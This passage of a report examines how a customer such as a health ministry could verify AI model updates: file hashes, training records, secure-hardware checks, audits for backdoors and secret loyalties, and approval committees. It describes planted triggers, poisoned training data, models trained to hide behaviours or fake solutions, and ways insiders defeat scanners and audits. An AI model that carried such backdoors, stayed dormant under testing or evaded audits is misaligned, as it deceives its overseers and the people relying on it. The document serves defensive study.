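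A hash also helps people find other copies of a file already known to be malicious. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the models was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick recognised it without downloading it, because the SHA-256 value listed on Ollama matched the malicious file's. The attacker could have defeated this check by changing any single character in the file.

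The Mir2k case also shows that the choice of files to hash matters. A GGUF file includes the chat template, so rewriting the template changes the file's hash. Düzgün points out that other common formats keep the template in a separate file. With those formats, a ministry that hashed only the weights would not notice a rewritten template.

These were real attacks through AI model files, but they were cruder than an attack by a trusted vendor would be. Mir2k had no established reputation to exploit, and the harmful code was a conventional program that a scanner can find once it is set to check the right place.

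### Records of how a model was made

To learn about changes made before approval, the ministry needs evidence about the training. The simplest kind is a signed training record. The vendor hashes the starting model, each training data file, the training code, the settings and the saved checkpoints, and the staff responsible sign the list of hashes.

Once the vendor has given such a record to someone outside the company, it cannot change its account of the training without being noticed. If researchers later find a backdoor in version 5, investigators can see which data the vendor said it used and who approved that data. They can then check whether the files the vendor kept match the record.

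The training record shows only what the vendor claimed and when. A dishonest vendor could train on one dataset and list another. Even an honest vendor might not know that 250 documents in the dataset it listed were poisoned, and the hash would not reveal the poisoning.

In conventional software, a reproducible build provides stronger evidence. An independent programmer builds the program from the public source code, using the same instructions as the vendor, and checks that the result is bit-for-bit identical to the vendor's release. Rebuilding LiteLLM from its public code would have exposed the October attack, since the malicious files were not in that code.

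Repeating the training of a large model exactly is much harder, partly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In a typical program, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Training involves an enormous number of sums, spread over many processors, and their order can depend on which processor finishes first. Each small difference affects the next training step, so two runs with the same data and settings can drift apart. A hash changes completely when any digit does, so the two models' hashes would differ even if the models behaved almost identically.

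Engineers can force the sums into a fixed order, but this usually slows training. The second run also needs matching hardware and software. Large runs are harder to repeat because machines break, training restarts and staff change settings partway through. Exact reproduction can be difficult even for conventional software, as British officials found when they tried to match Huawei's products to its source code. To reproduce a leading AI model, the second party would also need the vendor's confidential data and enough money to repeat one of the most expensive steps in making the model.

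Even an exact repeat of the training run would detect only some attacks. It would reveal an edit that an insider made to the weights after training, because the repeated run would not include that edit. But if the listed training data was poisoned, the repeated run would produce the same backdoor.

### Spot checks in secure hardware

Checking small samples of the training takes less computation than repeating all of it. One way to do this uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor sealed off from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. The processor hashes the program loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key that the chipmaker built in. This process, called hardware attestation, lets a distant customer confirm that a particular program is running on a genuine chip, provided the customer trusts the chipmaker and nobody has broken the chip's protections.

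*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such hardware to audit fine-tuning. The proposed system, AFTUNE, is for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model on the customer's data but is not allowed to see the model's weights. The ministry, for example, might have a model fine-tuned on its own incident reports this way.

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and training adjusts those layers over many steps. AFTUNE divides this work into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps. The company saves the values entering and leaving each block and immediately sends their hashes to the ministry. After training, the ministry chooses some blocks that the company could not have predicted. A program in the secure hardware checks that the saved values match the hashes, repeats the calculations in those blocks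 and compares the results. The program allows for small rounding differences, which are the main obstacle to exact reproduction. The ministry learns whether each block passed but never sees the weights.

The values leaving one block must also match those entering the next. If every block passed, the ministry would know that the company had trained the agreed starting model on the agreed data with the agreed settings. In practice it checks only a sample, so its chance of catching falsified work depends on how much the company falsified.

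Suppose a model has 32 layers and trains for 3,000 steps, and each block covers four layers and three steps, for a total of 8,000 blocks. If the company falsified 1% of them, checking 300 at random would give the ministry about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the company instead swapped in a backdoored model at a single moment and did all the other calculations honestly, only eight blocks would be false. The same 300 checks would then have about a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the ministry would have to check roughly 2,500 blocks to reach 95%. Jin and colleagues note that smaller blocks improve the odds when the customer checks the same share of them, but the company then has to compute more hashes and store more data.

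Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on real secure hardware with open models of several sizes. They describe the extra training time as low and the overhead of the checks as modest. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, give a stronger guarantee but need far more computation. With the best existing systems, running a model takes thousands of times more computation, and producing one word or piece of a word with a 13-billion-parameter model can take up to 15 extra minutes.

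AFTUNE would be useful against a company that slipped poisoned examples into the ministry's fine-tuning or skipped part of the training. It is much less useful against a malicious vendor that made the starting model. Jin and colleagues assume that the vendor has published that model's hash and that the customer can trust it. If an insider had already planted a backdoor in that model, every block could pass and the fine-tuned model might still contain the backdoor. The system also relies on the customer's own data being clean.

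### Models the customer never receives

If the vendor hosts the model, the ministry has no file to hash. The vendor can publish a hash of version 5, but the ministry sees only the answers, which could come from any model. It needs evidence that connects the published hash to the machine answering its requests.

Attestation can provide this evidence if the secure hardware measures the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. The ministry's computer would check the signed measurement before sending anything, and would encrypt each request so that only the measured machine could read it. Without that encryption, the vendor could show the ministry one machine and answer from another. Apple has described a similar design for Private Cloud Compute, its service for handling AI requests from its devices. It lists its server software in a public transparency log, and a device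 sends requests only to servers that attest to running listed software.

Very large models are harder to protect in this way. Jin and colleagues argue that many do not fit in the memory of one secure environment, and that support for secure environments varies among specialised AI processors. AFTUNE therefore applies its spot checks to answers as well. The company sends hashes of the values passing between groups of layers to the customer, who can have some of those layers recalculated in secure hardware. This can show that an answer came from the committed model, but the customer has to choose which answers to check.

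Without attestation, the ministry can only compare the model's behaviour over time, as Chauvin and colleagues did. But a vendor could keep the old model running to answer the test questions, or a backdoor in the new one could stay dormant during the tests.

Attestation would prevent both kinds of deception, because the new version would have a different measurement. A hostile owner could get around this by announcing version 6, publishing its hash and providing honest attestations for every machine that runs it. The ministry would then know which model it was using, but would still have to find out whether that model was safe.

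## What red-teaming and model inspection can find

Once the health ministry has confirmed which model it is running, it can test how that model behaves. A fixed test suite runs the same questions on every version. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, choosing each new question based on the previous answers. Testers with enough access can also inspect the model's weights or training data. Researchers have used all of these methods to expose planted behaviour in laboratory models, but their success depended heavily on what they knew beforehand and how well the behaviour had been hidden.

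### Starting from a suspect

Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare trigger, so a red team starts by asking who would benefit from a corrupted model. The ministry's suspects might be a medicine supplier, the vendor's new owner or a foreign intelligence service. For each suspect, testers write down what the model might do to help and when. The supplier would want favourable bid comparisons, while the intelligence service would want weak code in the patient-records system. The testers then create those situations, along with near-identical ones in which the suspect has nothing to gain. If the model prefers a bid only when it carries the supplier's name, the testers have something to investigate. For this reason, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* considers a specific beneficiary a useful starting point for defenders.

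The methods testers can use also depend on their access. In a black-box audit, they can only send the model text and read its replies. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its weights and activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. Testers with the training data can look for the examples that caused a harmful behaviour, without having to trigger it. A customer of a hosted model normally has only black-box access. A customer who downloads the weights can do a white-box audit, but vendors rarely hand over their training data.

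### The audit of secretly loyal models

The closest test of the ministry's problem is the May 2026 experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations, so that the models encouraged users with extreme views to commit violence that would benefit one politician. Many of the conversations taught the models to refuse when the user was not extreme or supported a different politician.

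The researchers then audited the models using five scripted techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its reply, so that it had to continue from there
- writing the start of a private "scratchpad" in which it seemed to plan its reply
- removing the chat format, so that it simply continued a piece of text
- letting it write the user's messages as well as its own.

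They repeated the audit with five levels of knowledge. For each model at each level, the table shows the share of 150 attempts in which the model admitted its loyalty or acted on it.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
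| Secret loyalties are possible, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Everything | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Detection was possible with the politician's name, but knowing the condition without the name did not help, perhaps because the models refused to encourage extremists who supported anyone else. With the name, the best technique on the 7-billion-parameter model was to ask it directly, which worked in 17% of attempts.

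At a success rate of 5% per attempt, a tester who makes 150 attempts should see several successes, but the tester also has to recognise them. An AI judge flagged 106 replies across all the models, and 35 of these were false alarms. Models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties. The researchers removed the false alarms by comparing each reply with the loyalty they had planted, which left no flagged replies from the three unmodified models. A real auditor could not make this comparison, because they would not know which loyalty, if any, had been planted.

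The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. Its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the unmodified ones until it was given full information. In that setting, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models. They also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, which apparently went along with extreme requests regardless of who benefited.

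Testing other names as controls helps with this problem. When the researchers gave the scripted audit full knowledge of the loyalty and tried five politicians' names on the 7-billion-parameter model, the name of the politician it was loyal to produced loyal replies in 18% of attempts, and the other four names did so in 4% to 8%. An auditor could in principle repeat this test for every plausible beneficiary and condition. The researchers consider an exhaustive search too expensive, but the cost depends on how many beneficiaries and conditions the auditor includes. With Banerjee's estimate of 25 high-priority beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the search would take 50,000 conversations, which a large vendor could afford. With 2,000 beneficiaries, it would take 4 million.

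Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and had a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, it was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three. These numbers are small, but Haiku was given neither the politician's name nor the activating condition. By contrast, auditors who knew the name questioned the models trained on these mixtures and exposed the loyalty in at most one of 150 attempts per model.

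A capable attacker would probably want a loyalty as selective as this one, but with a less conspicuous payload. Conversations that encourage political violence would alarm almost any reader, but the monitor would probably have found much less if the poisoned examples had ranked one supplier's bids slightly too high. The loyalty also activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, and the researchers expect that an attacker with better data could fix that.

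### Exercises with hidden objectives

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise had a more encouraging result. One group trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and four other teams looked for its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The objective also affected many ordinary answers, so the teams did not have to find a rare trigger.

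Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test cases, since a single model is weak evidence about auditing in general. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

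The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading the model's internals did less well than this black-box method, partly because the agent used them badly. In one case, a tool correctly pointed to programming puzzles, but the agent asked generic questions about them and missed that the model was faking solutions. An attempt to make the models more honest lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they did not have.

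The training method made a large difference. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned from demonstrations. The hardest to audit were those trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confession. On these models, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs across all the tools, even though it could make ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would have good reason to train a model this way.

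One of the behaviours resembles a narrow loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method had exposed nothing in the secretly loyal Qwen models until the auditor supplied the politician's name, so success on one kind of planted behaviour does not reliably predict success on another.

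Test models may also reveal their planted biases too readily, since an attacker would try to plant a bias that the model never mentions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted racial and gender biases in clinical settings and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how readily a model revealed its bias and how often black-box audits succeeded.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published an exercise testing ten ways to detect models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify those models either.

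### Recovering the trigger

Testers who have the model's weights can sometimes work out a backdoor's trigger without guessing who planted it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that does this for fixed-trigger backdoors. It relies on models memorising some of their training data, and poisoned examples particularly well.

The scanner first sends the model the special markers that normally structure a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of the poisoned examples it was trained on. It then picks out strings that recur in those fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

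*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about one in five. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that produce varied insecure code were harder to detect, and the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six such models. The ministry's patient-records backdoor would be of this kind, with an ordinary file name as its trigger.

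*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares these scores with those of several clean fine-tuned models. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest out of 49,152 tokens.

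In the main test, on two small models with fewer than 500 million parameters, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the trace the method looks for. The method failed on all eight, yet their backdoors still worked every time and their ordinary accuracy did not change. An insider who knows which scanner the vendor uses could do the same.

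Larger models are also harder to inspect. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which found that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models.

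Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find conditions such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of search methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, prompts that get around a model's safety rules and exist in clean models too. A ministry could therefore mistake an ordinary jailbreak for a planted backdoor.

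### Looking for suspicious activity inside the model

Testers can also look for signs that a model is about to misbehave by using a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that, more than 99% of the time, gave a backdoored model a higher score when it was about to misbehave than when it was behaving normally. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting examples that contained no hint of the trigger.

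Such a probe detects misbehaviour as it begins, so it cannot find a backdoor while the trigger is absent. It would be more useful as an alarm during everyday use, if the ministry ran the model on its own servers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes it as an open question whether probes would also work on models trained to defeat them.

Research on a harmless backdoor shows why it can be hard to know where to look for one. The developers of the Gaperon models trained them to switch language after a planted phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in reading the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. In each of the three model sizes studied, between three and six heads were on both lists. A defender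 could start by watching the parts that normally do the job the attacker wants done.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form unlike the model's usual representation of language, so a scan of those layers for anything resembling "French" would have missed it.

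### Models that recognise tests

Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes little difference to a fixed-trigger backdoor but matters a great deal for a general secret loyalty, because the model would determine when it was safe to act.

An attacker can also plant this caution deliberately. The conditions for activating the loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. That may be one reason Petri's invented conversations rarely activated it.

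AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditing and monitoring might degrade. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in its tests of unreleased models, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. These results concern leading models in general, and AISI did not present them as evidence of sabotage.

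The ministry can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real bids and incident reports from past years, in their original format and through the software its staff normally use. Running a sealed copy of the model also prevents the vendor from seeing the tests. Inspecting the weights avoids the problem of recognition because it does not depend on how the model behaves when tested.

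### Comparing an update with the previous version

When the vendor offers version 6, the ministry can give versions 5 and 6 the same inputs and concentrate on the differences, which most auditors in these experiments could not do. It should first run version 5 twice on those inputs to learn how much the answers vary by chance.

Suppose the ministry gives both versions 1,000 pairs of equally good bids from two firms, Alder and Birch, with the names assigned at random. Version 5 chooses Alder 500 times and version 6 chooses it 530 times. Version 6's result is not very suspicious on its own, since a fair model would land at least that far from 500 about 6% of the time. But the two versions disagree on only 80 pairs, and 55 of those changes favour Alder. If the changes were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 trials.

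That would justify an investigation but not prove an attack. Version 6 may have been trained on newer articles praising Alder. If the ministry made the same comparison for 50 firms, the chance of at least one result this extreme by luck would be about 5%. Staff who know the work should read the changed answers and set aside those that the vendor's release notes explain. The vendor should then have to explain the rest.

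Researchers can also compare two models' internals without deciding in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models from different companies and found an internal feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions in two Chinese-made models, and one linked to American exceptionalism in a model from Meta. Both corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. The method is promising for detecting a broad political slant introduced by an update, because such a slant affects many answers. A backdoor triggered by one file name might be much harder to detect. Khilar notes that these comparisons typically need about 100 million tokens of text and tens of hours on specialised processors.

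A large update makes the old and new versions harder to compare, because months of legitimate training change many answers. The vendor could help by releasing small changes separately and describing each one. Customers may also have to recalibrate their own detectors after an update. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) found that detectors of suspicious agent behaviour averaged 92.7% accuracy on the model they were trained on and 49.2% on others, which is no better than guessing. This finding may not carry over fully to vendor updates, because the backdoors were in the agents' instructions and tools, not in the weights, and successive versions of one model may differ less than rival companies' models do.

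Comparing two versions of a model reveals only what changed between them. If the older version already contained the backdoor, the comparison would miss it. After a sale, the most useful reference is therefore the last version released before the new owner took control. Even that would not have helped Crypto AG's later customers, who first bought its machines years after intelligence agencies had secretly taken over the company.

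### Choosing the testers

The ministry should use testers whom the vendor neither selects nor pays. A hostile owner who hires the testers can pick a firm that relies on a few standard questions, or end the contract when they ask for the training data. Even honest testers may hesitate to give bad news to a client who could replace them next year. Several customers could share the cost of independent testing, or a public body such as AISI could do the work, though a ministry that suspects a particular government should not rely on that government's testers.

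The ministry also knows things that a vendor's red team does not, such as which firms bid for its contracts and which officials have quarrelled with the vendor's new owner. Knowing the politician's name helped a lot in the secret-loyalty audit, so this local knowledge could help more than extra hours of general testing.

Testers should keep their questions secret. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to resist one set of prompts designed to extract confessions, the models also confessed less often in response to prompts they had never seen. An attacker who had the testers' actual questions could presumably train a model to resist them even more effectively. Testers also need to record the hash of the file they examine, or the vendor could give them a clean model and deliver a different one to customers.

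Even independent testers depend on the vendor for access to the weights, unless the weights are public. The evaluators who now work inside some AI companies do so on terms the companies have agreed to. The ministry's best opportunity to demand white-box access is before it signs the contract.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that version 6 contains a hidden loyalty, and its testers find nothing. If *d* is the chance that their audit would have exposed such a loyalty, and clean models never cause false alarms, the remaining probability is

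0.05 × (1 − *d*) / [0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.95].

A clean result lowers the ministry's suspicion from 5% to about 2.2% at the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, but only to about 3.9% at the 22% average for the hardest models. Either result favours the vendor but leaves a risk that the ministry might not accept for its patient records.

The weak point in this calculation is *d*, because researchers measured it on behaviours they had planted themselves. An attacker inside the vendor can run the standard audits before release and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Against that attacker, *d* could be close to zero, and a clean result would barely change the ministry's estimate of 5%. Repeating the same audit would not help much, since a model adjusted to pass once will probably pass again. A different method, or a list of suspects the attacker did not anticipate, has a better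 chance of finding something.

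## Approval by several people and outside committees

A failed test stops an update only if someone acts on the result. At the health ministry's vendor, that person could be a single release manager, and an attacker who controls the manager can ignore the tests. If several people have to approve the update, the attacker needs to control more of them. How much this helps depends on who chose the approvers, what they can see and whether they can actually refuse.

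### Who can refuse an update

The simplest arrangement is two-person authorisation, in which the vendor's software blocks a release until a second engineer approves it. This takes minutes. An internal release committee considers whether a version should go out at all, which may take days. The ministry can have its own acceptance board to decide whether a new version goes into service. It can also rely on an independent outside body, such as a regulator or a public testing institute.

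The table describes a sensible version of each. These are design suggestions, not a survey of current practice.

| | Members | Evidence they receive | Power to block | Emergency procedure | Who can dismiss members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | Two engineers from different teams | The exact change and the hash of the approved file | Either can refuse, and software enforces the refusal | A reserve pair on call, never one person alone | Their managers, and so the owner |
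| Internal release committee | Heads of testing and security, an engineer from another project, an independent director | Test results, training records, objections from staff | No release without a majority | Two members can approve a narrow repair for a few days, then the full committee confirms or reverses it | The chief executive or the board, and so the owner |
| Customer's acceptance board | The ministry's security, medical and purchasing staff, with an outside specialist | Release notes, the ministry's own comparison of versions, outside reports | Can refuse to install a version, or stop using a hosted one | Return to the last accepted version or to working by hand | The ministry |
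| Independent outside body | Specialists with no financial interest in the vendor | Weights, training data and private interviews with staff | Only what a law or contract gives it | Warn customers at once and investigate afterwards | A regulator, or several customers jointly |

A hostile acquirer can most easily replace the people who see the most evidence. A release committee can read the training data and question the engineers, but a new owner can dismiss its members on the first day. The ministry's board sees much less, but the owner has no power over it.

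The four reviewers also catch different attacks. A second engineer who checks the hash can stop an administrator from swapping the approved file, but the hash will still match if a researcher poisoned the training data before approval. The release committee might catch the poisoning by asking where an unexplained batch of examples came from, and the ministry's board might notice that bid comparisons had changed.

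Emergency procedures need as much care as normal ones, because an attacker can wait for an emergency, or invent one, to bypass the usual approvals.

### Five reviewers

Suppose the vendor's release committee has five members, a version needs three votes, and each member has a 5% chance of secretly working for an attacker. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker controls at least three members is

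10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116.

That is about 0.12%, or one in 860. A single approver would give the attacker a 5% chance, or one in 20.

Requiring more votes makes a malicious update harder to pass but a repair easier to obstruct.

| Votes needed to release | Chance that the attacker can pass a malicious update | Chance that the attacker can block a repair |
|---|---|---|
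| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures assume that honest members always recognise a malicious update and that each of the five members is compromised independently of the others. The second assumption fails if a hostile new owner appoints all five, because that owner then controls every vote. Even a 1% chance of such a takeover would raise the overall risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of that risk would come from the owner's power to appoint members.

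The vendor could divide the appointments instead. If the owner chose two members and outsiders chose three, a hostile owner would need one more vote. With the same 5% chance for each outsider, the owner would get that vote about 14% of the time. Raising the threshold to four votes would cut this to about 0.7%. But the owner's two members could then block any release, including one that removed a backdoor, so the ministry would need a way to return to an older version without the committee's consent.

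### The Huawei evaluation centre

The best-documented precedent for outside review of a distrusted vendor is Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, opened it in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff looked for security weaknesses in Huawei products that British phone and internet companies used.

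Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, but the government controlled much of its work, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of evaluations. It also sponsored the staff's security clearances, at the level Britain's intelligence services require. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year despite the pandemic.

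The oversight board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board judged whether the centre was competent and independent, and advised the National Security Adviser on whether the arrangement was controlling the risk, but it did not vote on individual products.

For years, the centre could not be sure that it was examining the right software. Its staff read source code, which programmers write, but phone companies installed binaries, the form that machines run. According to the trade website Commsrisk, the board reported in 2018 that the NCSC wanted every product to have repeatable builds, so that the centre could show that the installed binary matched the code it held. Capacity Media reported that the NCSC also found that Huawei had too little control over security-critical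 software from other companies. In 2020, Huawei met the matching requirement for eight builds. It promised that from that December, ten years after the centre opened, all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain would meet it too.

A hash can confirm that the model weights the ministry receives are the ones evaluators tested, but linking those weights to the training data is much harder.

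The board's confidence fell as it learned more. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) found that the arrangement had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In 2018 the board said that it could provide "only limited assurance" of this, and it repeated the phrase in 2019. The problem was poor engineering, and Li and Soo reported that the 2019 findings ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects. A careless flaw can still be as useful to a spy as a deliberate one. But because these flaws were careless, the centre's record gives little idea of how well its staff would have done against a vendor that was deliberately hiding something.

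The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, and in its seventh audit concluded that the controls had worked during 2020. But the board had agreed to leave several things out of the audit, including whether the whole arrangement was appropriate, whether the staff were technically competent and who had access to the building and computers. The auditors also found signs that the centre depended on Huawei. Its managing director ran its finances and staffing under a letter of authority from the company, which expired on 20 December 2020 and was replaced late. Huawei had also delivered hardware after the agreed deadline for six of nine requests. The board found no harm from these lapses, but a hostile vendor could cause similar ones deliberately.

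The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. It insisted that the NCSC alone should make this choice. The ministry's outside testers would need the same freedom.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its trade restrictions on Huawei. The NCSC was concerned that it could no longer get enough assurance about some products, and in July it advised phone companies to stop buying them. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The board had no say over Huawei's wider corporate strategy and could only report the effects of a change in the company's circumstances. A similar board at an AI vendor would need the power to reopen its earlier approvals after a sale.

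### Security committees in foreign-owned defence contractors

The United States has addressed the problem of an owner who appoints everybody more directly. A company needs a security clearance for its facilities to do classified work for the government, and foreign ownership can put that clearance at risk. The company can often keep its clearance by limiting what the owner controls.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner may have representatives on the company's board, but outside directors must outnumber them. These directors are US citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. A proxy agreement goes further and gives nearly all of the owner's votes to approved US citizens. The owner keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling or dissolving the company.

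In both cases the board must have a government security committee, made up of cleared directors and managers who do not represent the owner. The committee oversees the protection of classified information and of technology that needs an export licence. It also supervises contact with the parent company, including visits and electronic communications. The government's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approves the outside directors and reviews compliance every year. An owner who removes an outside director needs the agency's approval for the replacement.

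An AI vendor could adapt this design by giving such a committee control over releases and the staff who train models. A new owner would still collect the profits but could not quickly appoint people to approve a malicious update.

The existing committees, however, are meant to stop secrets from reaching the owner, not to stop the owner from influencing customers through a malicious update. Their members are mostly directors, who might notice an unexplained visit from the parent company but miss poisoned training data. The rules also apply only to companies that do classified work and have significant foreign ownership or influence, so they would not cover a hostile American acquirer with no foreign backing. A foreign health ministry would be relying on directors whose duty is to the United States.

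### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since October 2026, two leading AI companies have let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators have better access than most customers could negotiate, but the published arrangements rely on investigation and publicity and do not give the evaluators a vote on releases.

Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

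A company can redact much of the evidence in an outside review while leaving the conclusions intact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. If METR reviewed the ministry's vendor on those terms and reported no problems, the ministry would be trusting METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

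In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- **Transluce** has six weeks. It keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
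- **METR** plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and to test the company's monitoring.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that Transluce can take disputes to the committee. Transluce can therefore bypass a compromised manager, but not a compromised board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce also says its access is not comparable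 to an employee's.

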